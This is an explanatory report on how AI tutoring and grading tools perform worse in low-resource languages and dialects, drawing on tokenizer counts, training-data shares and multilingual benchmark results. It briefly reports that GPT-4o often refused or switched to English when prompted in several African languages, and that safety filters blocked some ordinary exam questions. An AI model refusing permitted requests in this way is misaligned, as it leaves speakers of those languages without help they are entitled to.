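# Language and dialect gaps in AI educational tools, and whether multilingual training closes them

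## What is a language gap in an educational tool, and what causes it?

AI educational tools answer pupils' questions, comment on their work, grade it or draft lessons for their teachers. Most recent ones run on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue text, which can then answer, explain and grade. Such a tool may accept questions in dozens of languages but work less well in some than in others. A gap is the difference between a model's scores in two languages, or in two varieties of one language. Researchers state it in percentage points, and the comparison is fair only on matched items, which are the same questions worded in each language or variety.

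Developers build a language model in stages. Pretraining, the first and largest, uses general text, much of it from the web. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good tutoring conversations. A low-resource language has little digital text to train on, however many people speak it. Telugu, from southern India, has around 100 million speakers, according to *On the First Computer Science Research Paper in an Indian Language* (2026). Yet *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), a joint test by government AI institutes, counts it among the lower-resourced languages.

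Gaps also occur within a language. Schools, exams and publishers use its standard variety, but many pupils grow up speaking a dialect, a regional or social variety with its own regular grammar, vocabulary and pronunciation. Others study in a language that is not their first. Pupils who are still learning English while attending a school that teaches in it are called English learners.

### Four kinds of gap

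Suppose a pupil in the Indian state of Telangana says the lowest common multiple of 8 and 4 is 4. The teacher marks this wrong, since the right answer is 8, and the pupil asks a tutoring tool in Telugu why. The exercise comes from a collection of mathematics questions that *Multilingual Performance Biases of Large Language Models in Education* (Gupta, Pal Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) used to test language models as teachers in seven languages. In that collection, experts linked the answer 4 to confusing factors with multiples.

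The most obvious failure is a wrong answer, as when the tool gets the mathematics right in English but wrong in Telugu. Weaker teaching is harder to spot. The tool gives the correct number but misses the confusion behind the pupil's mistake, or gives the solution when a hint would have been enough. Grading is unfair when an automatic grader gives a pupil's written reasoning a lower mark than the same reasoning would earn in English or in the standard variety of the language.

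Curriculum alignment is how closely content matches the topics, order, level, terms and examples that a school system prescribes. Content in the pupil's language can be correct and well explained but still poorly aligned, because it uses a term that the pupil's textbook does not or a method from a later year. One of Gupta and colleagues' sample questions asks for the price of three pencils in pounds and pence, which would not suit a course that uses another currency. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026), a collection of exam questions in 91 languages, separates out questions whose correct answer depends on the country, including some on topics where national curricula differ. A tool with perfect Telugu could still get such a question wrong without information about where the pupil goes to school.

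### Splitting the question into tokens

The model receives the pupil's sentence as tokens, pieces of text that are often parts of words. Developers set the list of possible tokens in advance, using a sample of text that is usually mostly English. Letter sequences that are common in the sample get their own tokens, while rare ones are split into smaller pieces, sometimes single bytes. One Telugu character takes up three bytes. A question in English therefore needs little more than one token per word, while the same question in Telugu needs many more.

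The number of extra tokens depends on the model. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) counted tokens in about 2,000 professionally translated sentences. The Telugu sentences needed 8.32 times as many tokens as the English ones with GPT-4's tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens), 3.77 times with DeepSeek-V3's, 1.94 times with the one GPT-4o and GPT-5 share, and 1.46 times with the tokenizer of Sarvam-30B, a model built for Indian languages. Providers charge by the token, so the cost rises in proportion. The paper estimates that a chatbot handling 100,000 conversations a month on GPT-4o would cost about 56,600 rupees in English and 109,800 in Telugu.

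Typing habits also matter, because the script affects how many tokens a text takes. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) notes that Telugu on the web often mixes Telugu script with Latin letters. Pupils may well type their questions the same way. GPT-4's tokenizer uses a quarter as many tokens for Telugu in Latin letters as for the same text in Telugu script, while Sarvam-30B's uses 12% more for the Latin version.

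Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, made a similar count for 20 African languages, using eleven tokenizers for most of them. Amharic, which has its own script, needed 2.47 times as many tokens per word as English on Google's Gemma 4, 7.36 times on GPT-5, and 9.68 times on both Llama 3.1 and the older GPT-4 tokenizer. Hausa, which is written in Latin letters, needed only 1.35 times as many on GPT-5. Models produce output one token at a time, so text that needs more tokens takes longer to generate. Less of it also fits in the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can handle at once. On GPT-5's tokenizer, a window of 128,000 tokens holds about 105,000 English words but only 14,000 Amharic ones, and a tutoring tool has to fit the textbook passage and the earlier conversation in that window.

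These ratios are per word. One Amharic word often expresses what takes several words in English, so the gap in token counts over a whole passage is probably smaller. The gap also depends on the model. Between Llama 3.1 and Llama 4, Meta enlarged the token list from 128,000 entries to about 200,000 and trained on far more multilingual text. The average ratio for Amharic and Tigrinya, which share a script, fell from 9.26 to 3.24.

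It is less clear that extra tokens make answers worse. Somide compared the token ratios with GPT-4o's published accuracy in 15 African languages and found no correlation (r = 0.04). Amharic had by far the highest ratio and a middling accuracy of 59%, while Wolof, at 1.52 times English, had 37%. A comparison of 15 languages on one model cannot rule out an effect, but the Wolof result fits Somide's interpretation that accuracy depends more on how much text in a language the model was trained on.

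### Uneven training text

That amount varies enormously. Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages from which many developers take pretraining text. Gupta and colleagues list its language shares for March 2025, together with numbers of speakers and of Wikipedia articles:

| Language | Share of Common Crawl | Speakers (millions) | Wikipedia articles (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 42.8% | 1,500 | 6,973 |
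| Farsi | 0.74% | 127 | 1,034 |
| Arabic | 0.68% | 411 | 1,259 |
| Ukrainian | 0.62% | 39 | 1,371 |
| Hindi | 0.20% | 609 | 165 |
| Telugu | 0.02% | 96 | 111 |

Ukrainian has fewer than half as many speakers as Telugu but about thirty times its share of the archive. Per speaker, English has more than a hundred times as many pages as Telugu. The shares count web pages by their main language, according to Common Crawl's documentation, so they don't measure the length or quality of the pages. They also describe the archive before developers filter and reweight it for training. Common Crawl acknowledges that its data "has always been biased towards English content". More recent surveys of websites show a similar gap. English was the language of 49.7% of sites in June 2026 (W3Techs, 2026), and Telugu of less than 0.1% in July (W3Techs, *Usage of Telugu as content language broken down by operating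 systems*, 2026).

For the pupil in Telangana, the shortage means that the model's training data contains few examples of Telugu speakers asking about multiples, and even fewer of teachers answering. Classroom language may be scarce even in languages with plenty of general text. Gupta and colleagues found that tutoring conversations in Czech switched between levels of formality so often that it was distracting, and they suspect that the language of Czech classrooms rarely appears on the internet. Across their tasks, performance only "somewhat" followed the amount of training text.

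### Working out the answer

When a pupil asks a question in Telugu, an AI tool may do part of its working in English, whereas an English-speaking pupil's question, the working and the reply are all in one language. *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability* (2026) reports from earlier studies that the reasoning models write out before answering often drifts towards English when the prompt doesn't specify a language.

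Models' internal processing also seems to favour English. *LinguaMap* (2026) summarises several studies in which models such as Llama 2 processed other languages through English-like internal representations. According to *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025), researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku has circuits common to all languages as well as language-specific ones, and that English often prevails when languages compete. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes an experiment in 11 languages that cut the written reasoning short to see whether the model could already give the right answer. It often could in well-resourced languages, but less often in low-resource ones, and its internal processing resembled that for English across languages.

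It is unclear how much models rely on English internally when they work in other languages. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) applied three measuring techniques to the same internal states of one model and got three different mixtures of languages. To the extent that models do rely on English, meaning can change both when they convert the input into English and when they convert the answer back. If the Telugu word for "multiple" were converted to "factor", the tool would repeat the pupil's own mistake.

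School subjects also require facts, and a fact that a model has learned in one language is not always available in another. Cross-lingual transfer is the name for improvement in one language that comes from training on another. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, measured it with 2,048 invented facts, one of them about a company that sells silver-plated bicycles. They trained models from scratch on two languages and controlled how often each fact appeared in each: never, 20 times, 100 times or 1,000 times. They then fitted the equation

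accuracy in A = α + β_A × (exposures in A) + β_B × (exposures in B)

in which A is the language of the test question and B the other language. The ratio β_B/β_A gives the value of meeting a fact in the other language compared with meeting it in the language of the question. Full sharing would give 100%. For English and Arabic, averaging both directions, the result was 0.9% in a model with 360 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and 5.9% in one with 7 billion.

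English and Arabic differ in many ways, including grammar and script, so Gaber and colleagues also trained a model on two copies of English that were identical except that each had its own set of tokens. Transfer was again about zero. Separate tokens alone are therefore enough to stop knowledge from transferring. Telugu and English, which use different scripts, have few tokens in common.

The percentages come from small bilingual models without fine-tuning, so they are not estimates for a commercial tutor. Evidence from other models also suggests a gap between languages. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026), a model could produce only a minority of the facts it had learned in English when asked in Persian, with a transfer score of 39.9%. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that frontier models, answering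 without step-by-step reasoning, consistently failed on facts that appear in only one language's Wikipedia when asked in another language.

A model that fails to answer a question may still have the relevant fact stored. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) shows that models recover more facts when they search for the answer through several languages. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) distinguishes two possible explanations for a failure, using the example of an Indian organisation's founding date. If the model cannot recognise the organisation's name outside Hindi, its guesses in other languages should fall almost anywhere in history. If it recognises the name but answers less consistently, its guesses should scatter around the right year, so asking several times and combining the answers should help.

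Problems can also arise when the tool writes and displays its reply. Vij and colleagues tested two older open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and found replies that mixed languages in every language except English and French. Gibberish was more common in Telugu, Farsi and Kiswahili. Developers often limit reply length in tokens, and on GPT-4o a limit that just fits an explanation in English would cut off the same explanation in Telugu about halfway through. Switching to English wouldn't help most Indian pupils, since only around 10% of Indians speak it proficiently.

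### Why the choice of model matters

A school with a small budget or an unreliable internet connection has good reason to choose a small model that runs on its own computers. *Efficiency Measured in English* (Pramod, 2026) observes that developers offer small models to low-resource communities as the affordable option. Its main example is TinyLlama, a 2024 model with 1.1 billion parameters. TinyLlama's token list covers about 1% of the Telugu script, and it splits the average Telugu word into 21 tokens, compared with 1.34 for a word in Latin letters. Its context window therefore holds 97 Telugu words, compared with 1,528 English ones. The program gives no error message when this happens.

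Small models also lose more accuracy. On exam questions whose answers do not depend on the country, Romanou and colleagues found that open models with up to 8 billion parameters scored about 8 to 17 points lower in the original language than in English translation. Four commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored at most about one point lower. GPT-5.5 made the translations without a full human check, so differences of a point or two mean little, but a gap of 8 to 17 points is hard to attribute to translation.

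Across the open models, Romanou and colleagues found no reliable evidence that the language gap narrows as models grow, although Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, trailed its English score by only 1.2 points. Models also differ in which languages they support. In the 2025 tests by Gupta and colleagues, Telugu had the lowest average of the seven languages, largely because of Command-A and Mistral Large, neither of which officially supports it.

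A low-priced model does not have to handle Telugu script poorly. In the worked example by Arimbur and colleagues, the chatbot that costs 109,800 rupees a month in Telugu on GPT-4o would cost about 5,200 on Sarvam 105B, though they did not compare the quality of the answers.

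## Do models still know less when asked in another language?

The strongest models of late 2026 do almost as well on translated exam questions as on the English versions. Small models still do much worse in low-resource languages than in English, and most of the world's languages have no such test.

Much of the evidence comes from MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), an English collection of multiple-choice questions from school and university subjects, and from Global-MMLU, which extends it to 42 languages. Developers often report a model's relative score, which is its score in a language as a percentage of its English score. In late 2026, Anthropic's developer page *Multilingual support* gave relative scores on Global-MMLU for 14 languages. Claude Fable 5.2 had 98.5% in Yoruba, a major language of Nigeria, and at least 99.2% in the other 13. The small model Haiku 5.5 had 87.0%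 in Yoruba and 94.0% in Swahili. Romanou and colleagues found a similar difference between large commercial models and small open ones.

A year earlier the picture was very different. In October 2025, Anthropic was reporting Yoruba scores between 46.1% (Haiku 3.5) and 78.9% (Opus 4). But the test changed between the two dates. The older figures come from MMLU questions that professional translators had put into 14 languages, while the newer ones come from Global-MMLU, with the models at their maximum reasoning effort. A later version of Anthropic's *Multilingual support* still used the older test and adds some models from in between:

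| Model | Test | Hindi | Bengali | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 3.5 | Older | 80.1% | 72.9% | 64.7% | 46.1% |
| Haiku 4.5 | Older | 92.4% | 90.4% | 78.3% | 52.7% |
| Opus 4.1 | Older | 96.8% | 95.7% | 89.8% | 80.3% |
| Haiku 5.5 | Global-MMLU | 96.6% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 87.0% |
| Opus 5.5 | Global-MMLU | 99.2% | 98.6% | 98.3% | 96.3% |
| Fable 5.2 | Global-MMLU | 99.4% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 98.5% |

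On the older test, Haiku 4.5 improved on Haiku 3.5 by 17.5 points in Bengali but by only 6.6 in Yoruba, even with the advantage of extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before answering. Haiku 5.5, on the newer test, scored 34 points higher in Yoruba than Haiku 4.5 had on the older one. Some of that rise could come from the change of test, but it is hard to tell how much because no model appears in both sets of results.

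OpenAI's results also show how recent the improvement is. In August 2024, OpenAI published scores on about 500 school science questions in English and five African languages. GPT-4o got 94.8% in English, 86.5% in Swahili and 65.8% in Yoruba. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo got 80.3%, 62.1% and 27.3% in the same languages, and only 6.1% in Amharic. That is far worse than guessing, so the model was probably failing to give a usable answer. In August 2025, OpenAI tested GPT-5 on professionally translated MMLU questions. According to Slator, a news site for the language industry, the reasoning version of GPT-5 did marginally better than its predecessor o3 in Yoruba, Swahili, Hindi and Bengali, and slightly worse in Arabic and several European languages.

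### From relative scores to wrong answers

A relative score close to 100% can still mean noticeably more wrong answers. The error rate in a language is

errors = 100% − (English accuracy × relative score)

Anthropic's page does not give Claude Fable 5.2's accuracy in English, so the calculation uses an assumed figure. A reasonable guess is 95%, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that model's average over the 42 languages as 94.0%. The error rate would then rise from 5.0% in English to 6.4% in Yoruba. If English accuracy were 93%, it would rise from 7.0% to 8.4%.

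For Haiku 5.5 the difference is much larger. If we assume its English accuracy is 88%, a relative score of 87.0% means that it gets 12% of questions wrong in English and 23.4% in Yoruba.

Multiple-choice questions also make weak models look better than they are, because a model can guess among the options, which it can't do when a pupil asks it an open question. With four options, a model that understood no Yoruba would still get about a quarter of the questions right. If Haiku 3.5 had 80% accuracy in English, its relative score of 46.1% would mean 37% accuracy in Yoruba. Assuming it guessed whenever it didn't know, it would have known about 73% of the answers in English and only 16% in Yoruba.

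For the best models, the remaining gap is so small that details of the method matter as much. Anthropic excluded questions that its safety filters blocked or that the model left unanswered. These made up to 1.7% of the questions for any one score, which is more than Fable 5.2's shortfall in Yoruba.

An average over many languages can hide a weak one. Fable 5.1 averaged 93.0% on MILU, a test of culturally grounded knowledge in English and ten Indian languages, including Telugu. If Telugu alone were 10 points below the others, the average would drop by less than one point. In June 2026, Anthropic also reported that Claude Mythos 5 averaged 90.5% on the original INCLUDE, which takes questions from regional exams in 44 languages instead of translating them. The same model averaged 93.2% on Global-MMLU. The two tests use different questions, so the 2.7-point difference does not measure a language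 gap, but the model clearly scores well on untranslated questions too.

### PISA questions in 43 languages

PISA, the OECD's international survey of what 15-year-olds can do, is a good source of questions matched across languages because specialists check its translations against each other. For *mmPISA-bench*, Sapenov and Savelka (2026) collected 25 of its multiple-choice questions, 11 in mathematics and 14 in reading, in 43 official translations, and made a second version of each translation with Google Translate. They asked GPT-5.1 and Claude each version five times at each of five effort levels, which produced 107,500 answers.

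Claude Opus 4.5 cannot run without reasoning, so the smaller Haiku 4.5 replaced it in the two settings without reasoning. In one of these, the models received the prompt twice, because earlier research had found that repetition can help. The table shows average accuracy across all the languages.

| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.1, official translation | GPT-5.1, machine translation | Claude, official translation | Claude, machine translation |
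|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.9% | 79.8% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| None, prompt repeated | 84.2% | 85.5% | 86.6% | 87.0% |
| Low | 93.7% | 94.3% | 94.6% | 95.5% |
| Medium | 94.7% | 94.9% | 96.2% | 96.6% |
| High | 95.7% | 96.1% | 96.6% | 97.4% |

The settings without reasoning don't allow a fair comparison of the two companies' models, because GPT-5.1 replied with just a letter, while the prompt for Claude invited it to write out its reasoning first. Haiku 4.5 produced almost 50 times as much text.

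Reasoning effort affected GPT-5.1's scores more than language did. It scored an average of 17 points lower without reasoning than at high effort, while its best and worst languages at high effort were 9.6 points apart. If a school sets a tutoring tool to answer quickly, to save money or to keep pupils from waiting, the tool may not match the scores that Anthropic obtained at maximum effort.

Most of the differences between individual languages are probably noise. With 25 questions, each question is worth 4 percentage points. Asking each one five times shows how consistently the model answers it, but doesn't increase the number of questions. At high effort, GPT-5.1 scored 90.4% in Spanish and 92.8% in Kazakh, which is weak evidence that it knows Kazakh better. With no reasoning, its English score of 76.8% was below the average for all 43 languages. Greek is a more plausible weak spot, since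 it had Claude's lowest score at high effort (88.0%) and shared GPT-5.1's lowest (90.4%), but two or three badly worded questions could explain those scores.

The models tended to be less accurate in languages that cost more to use. The correlation between cost and accuracy was −0.48 for Claude and −0.34 for GPT-5.1 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). On Claude, Thai cost 2.22 times as much as English, and accuracy was 5.1 points lower. On GPT-5.1, Greek cost 1.69 times as much as German, and accuracy was 5.3 points lower. Each of these accuracy gaps amounts to only slightly more than one question, so the general tendency is better supported than either example. The extra cost comes partly from splitting the text into more tokens and partly from longer reasoning.

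Models were as accurate or slightly more accurate on the Google Translate versions in every row of the table. Sapenov and Savelka take this as a sign that good machine translation is often adequate for testing models in more languages. The finding also makes Global-MMLU's scores somewhat easier to trust, because part of that test is machine-translated too. But all the languages in the experiment have enough text and institutional support for an official PISA translation. A poor translation into a language with little text could lower a model's score even if the model knew the answer.

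Claude sometimes wrote its reasoning in Russian when asked a question in Kazakh, and repeating the question under identical settings could produce reasoning in Kazakh. In one example, about which forum replies addressed a question about giving aspirin to a chicken, both versions reached the same answer. Sapenov and Savelka noticed the switch only because one of them speaks both languages. Russian reasoning under a Kazakh question might still confuse a pupil or teacher.

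Most of the languages likely to show a gap are not among the 43. The set includes Basque, Icelandic and Georgian, but no languages that originated in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa, such as Hindi, Bengali, Telugu, Swahili or Yoruba.

### Indian entrance exams in Hindi and English

*IndicEval* (Bharti, Azad and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for Hindi from real exams. It uses multiple-choice questions, in English and Hindi, from India's entrance exams for engineering (JEE) and medicine (NEET) and from its civil-service exam (UPSC). Its detailed results are for Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3 70B, which date from 2024 and early 2025. The table gives the English score minus the Hindi score in percentage points, first with only the question and then with a prompt to reason step by step. A negative number means the model did better in Hindi.

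| Exam | Gemini, question only | Gemini, step by step | Llama, question only | Llama, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEE physics | 15.3 | −1.1 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| JEE chemistry | 2.6 | 5.3 | 15.8 | 7.0 |
| NEET physics | 7.7 | −2.0 | 12.9 | −13.8 |
| NEET chemistry | 26.0 | 10.0 | 1.1 | 6.0 |
| NEET biology | −7.5 | 0.0 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| UPSC | 2.1 | 1.8 | 27.5 | 11.4 |
| Simple average | 7.7 | 2.3 | 13.0 | 4.8 |

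Individual results vary too much to support conclusions about particular subjects. The NEET physics set has only 42 questions in each language, so one question changes the score by 2.4 points. The two language versions also don't fully match. The UPSC history set, for example, has 110 questions in English and 115 in Hindi, so some of the difference in scores may come from the questions themselves. Bharti and colleagues mention gaps of around 35 and even 40 points, but the largest in their detailed results is 27.5.

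On average, both models did worse in Hindi than in English. Reasoning step by step helped in both languages, but it helped more in Hindi and cut each model's average gap by more than half. Gemini's score on NEET chemistry, for example, rose from 44% to 84% in Hindi and from 70% to 94% in English. These results can't be used to estimate the size of the gap in late 2026, when even Haiku 5.5 had a relative score of 96.6% in Hindi. But they are a reason to check how a tool prompts its model, particularly if the model is older or smaller.

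### African languages

The widest gaps are in African languages. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, October 2026) compiles results for AfroBench-Lite, a set of seven tasks in 14 African languages and English. GPT-4.1 averaged 81.0% in English and 67.0% in the African languages, and Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 79.7% and 66.5%. The open model Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, scored 79.5% in English but only 52.6% in the African languages. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, well before the report.

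The drop in accuracy from English to African languages depended on the task. GPT-4.1 identified the topic of a text nearly as well in African languages (84.8%) as in English (89.7%), but its accuracy in mathematics fell from 82.4% to 59.9%. Gemma 3's accuracy in mathematics fell from 87.6% to 47.5%. A tool may therefore recognise that a question is about fractions but still answer it incorrectly.

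Some of the scores reflect the format of the answers more than the models' knowledge. GPT-4.1 got 71.4% on the English MMLU questions, less than the older and smaller Gemma 2 (75.6%). Llama 4 got 11.2%, well below chance. These figures make sense only if the models often failed to give answers in the expected format, so the averages are rough.

In a separate comparison of reading comprehension across world regions, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 also scored lower in African languages (61% to 77%) than in those of western, northern and southern Europe (87% to 93%).

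Azime and colleagues suspect that models do worse in African languages partly because they have too little training text in them. African languages account for less than 0.5% of the documents in FineWeb2, a multilingual collection of web text that excludes English. The researchers ranked the 14 languages in AfroBench-Lite by how much text each has in FineWeb2 and by how well GPT-4o performs in each relative to English. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.85 for identifying topics and 0.64 for translation, where 1 means the order is identical and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. Swahili, which has the most text, did best, and Wolof was among the weakest.

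These figures are imprecise because they cover only 14 languages. A rough 95% confidence interval for the translation figure is about 0.2 to 0.9. Some of the test material is also faulty, and Azime and colleagues attribute Yoruba's low translation score to known problems in the translation test. Still, the pattern fits Somide's view that accuracy depends more on training text than on token counts.

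A model has to reply in the right language before its accuracy matters. Azime and colleagues prompted GPT-4o in various African languages and used software to identify the language of each reply. GPT-4o answered reliably in Swahili, but in Tigrinya, Oromo, Bambara and several others it often refused or switched to another language, usually English.

Newer models have probably closed much of this gap in the better-supported languages, as the Yoruba scores suggest. It is harder to say whether they have done so in the others. Azime and colleagues sorted African languages into four groups by the amount of text available, translation quality, number of speakers and whether a country that uses the language has a national AI policy. Yoruba and Swahili, the only two sub-Saharan languages on Anthropic's page, are both in the top group of 15. So are Igbo and Chichewa, which Anthropic names alongside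 Yoruba as examples of low-resource languages in Global-MMLU. Wolof, Lingala and Luganda are two groups lower, among 33 languages that they call "emerging". All the African languages that lack even a standard translation test are below those.

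## Do models diagnose errors, give feedback and tutor as well in other languages?

A tutor helping the pupil who gave 4 as the lowest common multiple of 8 and 4 has to know the right answer, but also find the confusion behind the mistake and help without giving the solution away. Exam questions don't test those last two skills. *From Solver to Tutor* (2026) sets models tasks based on six principles of teaching (challenge, explanation, modelling, practice, questioning and feedback) and judges their replies on 22 criteria. *Tutors of tomorrow?*, from MBZUAI, an AI university in Abu Dhabi, compares seven language models with human tutors on mathematics problems. Some of the models often revealed the answer too soon, and expert human tutors gave the best guidance on what to do next.

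### Four teaching tasks

Gupta and colleagues tested whether models perform these skills as well in other languages as in English. They used six models from 2024 and early 2025: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B, Mistral Large and Command-A. Each model did four tasks, with 200 items for tutoring and 1,000 for each of the others.

To identify a misconception, the model takes a multiple-choice question and a pupil's wrong answer and picks the likely cause from four options. For the pupil who answered 4, the options are confusing factors with multiples, subtracting instead of adding in word problems, rounding up instead of down, and adding instead of multiplying when expanding brackets. This item is easy because only the first option concerns multiples. Many others are probably as easy, since Gupta and colleagues drew the wrong options at random from the whole collection.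 A high score doesn't show that a model could name the misconception without a list.

The feedback selection task uses the same collection. In one question, a film starts at 8.50 pm and lasts 2 hours and 52 minutes, and a pupil says it finishes at 11.02 pm. From four comments, the model should choose the reminder that an hour has 60 minutes, not 100. The other three comments go with the right answer and two other wrong answers.

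For tutoring, the model teaches a weaker model that plays the pupil. In one problem, Sam wants to sell 120 crates of bread in a week. The simulated pupil correctly adds Sam's sales to get 65 crates, but then counts the weekend's 20 again and concludes that Sam fell 35 crates short instead of 55. The pupil is instructed to keep its solution unless it has a strong reason to change it. The tutor has the right answer and must lead the pupil to it without stating it.

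Translation grading comes from language teaching and is much simpler than grading an essay. The model marks two translations of an English sentence from 1 to 5. One is a machine translation, and the other is a copy of it with a random word swapped in. For "It is a kind of tomato", the altered Hindi copy means "Brother is a kind of tomato". The model succeeds only if it gives the altered copy a lower mark. A model that marked at random would succeed 40% of the time, because the two marks would be equal one time in five, and the altered copy would get the lower mark in half of the remaining cases.

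The table shows the average of the six models in each language, calculated from the preprint's detailed scores with instructions in English.

| Language | Misconceptions | Feedback | Tutoring | Translation grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95.5% | 41.3% | 80.7% | – |
| Ukrainian | 94.4% | 35.8% | 75.0% | 97.4% |
| Arabic | 92.2% | 34.9% | 75.4% | 98.5% |
| Hindi | 92.4% | 35.5% | 73.6% | 82.6% |
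| Farsi | 92.4% | 34.4% | 69.4% | 95.0% |
| Czech | 94.6% | 36.8% | 33.3% | 98.4% |
| Telugu | 89.9% | 31.2% | 36.6% | 53.0% |

The models identified misconceptions in Czech almost as well as in English and graded Czech translations almost perfectly, but their tutoring score was 47 points lower. A developer who tested only the first two skills would have missed this gap.

The preprint also gives an average for each language, excluding translation grading: 70.9% in English, 67.8% in Ukrainian, 67.4% in Arabic, 66.2% in Farsi, 63.1% in Hindi, 55.3% in Czech and 49.7% in Telugu. These averages appear to count misconceptions and feedback twice, once with English instructions and once with translated ones. Calculating them this way gives exactly the published figures for English, Hindi and Telugu, but lower ones for Arabic (65.1%), Ukrainian (64.3%) and Farsi (63.0%). The large gaps for Czech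 and Telugu remain either way, but the order of the languages in the middle is unreliable.

Scores varied at least as much between models as between languages. GPT-4o averaged 76.9%, Gemini 74.3% and Claude 50.0%. Gemini was the most consistent across languages. Mistral Large was the least consistent, scoring 82.0% on tutoring in English and 2.9% in both Czech and Telugu.

### How the tutoring score works

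A tutor could get every simulated pupil to the right answer simply by stating it. To prevent this, the tutoring score combines two rates. S is the percentage of conversations in which the pupil reaches the answer, and A is the percentage in which the pupil reaches it without the tutor having told it first. The score is their harmonic mean:

tutoring score = 2 × S × A / (S + A)

The score is a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of its two numbers, so a high success rate cannot make up for constantly giving away the answer. In English, GPT-4o succeeded in 96.0% of conversations and gave away the answer in 2.5%, so A was 93.5% and the score was 94.7%. In Telugu, it succeeded in 77.5% and gave away the answer in 40.5%, so A was 37.0% and the score was 50.1%.

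| Tutor | Language | Success (S) | Telling | Success without telling (A) | Tutoring score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | English | 96.0% | 2.5% | 93.5% | 94.7% |
| GPT-4o | Telugu | 77.5% | 40.5% | 37.0% | 50.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | English | 93.5% | 1.0% | 92.5% | 93.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Telugu | 61.0% | 4.0% | 57.0% | 58.9% |
| Mistral Large | Telugu | 59.0% | 57.5% | 1.5% | 2.9% |
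| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | English | 96.5% | 84.0% | 12.5% | 22.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Telugu | 85.5% | 69.0% | 16.5% | 27.7% |

GPT-4o's score dropped in Telugu mostly because it gave the answer away more often. If it had done so as rarely as in English, its score would have been about 76%, even with the lower success rate. Gemini withheld the answer in Telugu, but more than a third of its simulated pupils never reached it.

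### Which gaps come from the language?

Machine translation could account for some of the gaps. Gupta and colleagues translated the questions, misconceptions and comments with Microsoft's Azure Translate. They checked a sample and found the translations decent but harder to follow than the English, so they warn that a drop from English may come from the translation rather than the model. To help separate the two, they compare models, since all six were given the same translations. GPT-4o identified 95.2% of misconceptions in Telugu, against 97.6% in English, so the Telugu items must have been mostly understandable. Command-A's 85.5% on the same items therefore reflects a weakness in Command-A.

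This check works less well for feedback, where even the best score in Telugu was 45.2%. It is also inconclusive for translation grading. The Telugu translations scored 0.639 on an automatic quality measure, while those in the other five languages scored between 0.793 and 0.840. If the Telugu translation that was meant to be good already contained errors, a careful grader might have given both versions the same low mark, which counts as a failure. Llama (33.7%) and Command-A (25.2%) scored below chance in Telugu, as they would if they often gave equal marks, but Claude scored 81.0%.

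Gupta and colleagues did not translate the tutoring problems, so translation cannot explain the tutoring results, but the simulated pupil can. The pupil is a weaker model that also has to converse in Telugu or Czech, and if it misunderstands a good hint, the tutor's success rate falls. Repeated failures by the pupil may also lead the tutor to state the answer. GPT-4o's 45-point fall therefore reflects both the tutor and the pupil. Differences between tutors are easier to interpret because all the tutors were tested with the same pupil. In Telugu, Gemini scored 58.9% and Mistral Large 2.9%, so the choice of tutor mattered a great deal.

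Some low scores have nothing to do with language. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave away the answer in 84.0% of its English conversations, so it scored poorly on this measure of tutoring in English and only slightly higher in Telugu. Including Claude lowers the average tutoring gap between English and Telugu from 54 points to 44.

The feedback selection task has a similar flaw. In English, Claude chose the expected comment only 17.0% of the time, below the 25% that random choice would give. All the models tended to pick the comment written for the correct answer, on the grounds that it gave the pupil the most information about that answer. The test uses a different criterion for good feedback, and this mismatch occurred in English as well.

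The preprint emphasizes the drop from English. The version in the conference proceedings, *Are Large Language Models for Education Reliable Across Languages?* (2025), adds German and Mandarin and concludes more mildly that at least some models "more or less maintain their levels of performance across all languages". According to a third party's notes, *Per-language accuracy data for Hindi, Mandarin, and Arabic* (2026), the revised averages are 66.8% for German and 64.6% for Mandarin. The milder conclusion fits the misconception task, in which GPT-4o never scored more than about 3 points below its English result. But it is hard to reconcile with the preprint's tutoring scores in Telugu and Czech, where no model except Claude came within 20 points of its English score, and Claude scored badly in every language. Both versions advise schools and developers to test a model in the language and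 on the task they need.

### Newer models

The six models are no longer current, and newer models have a much smaller knowledge gap between languages. It is less clear whether their teaching has improved as much. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a survey from October, still treats it as an open question whether models can diagnose errors, give step-by-step support and withhold the answer as well when the language changes. Each of the 2026 tests covers only part of the problem.

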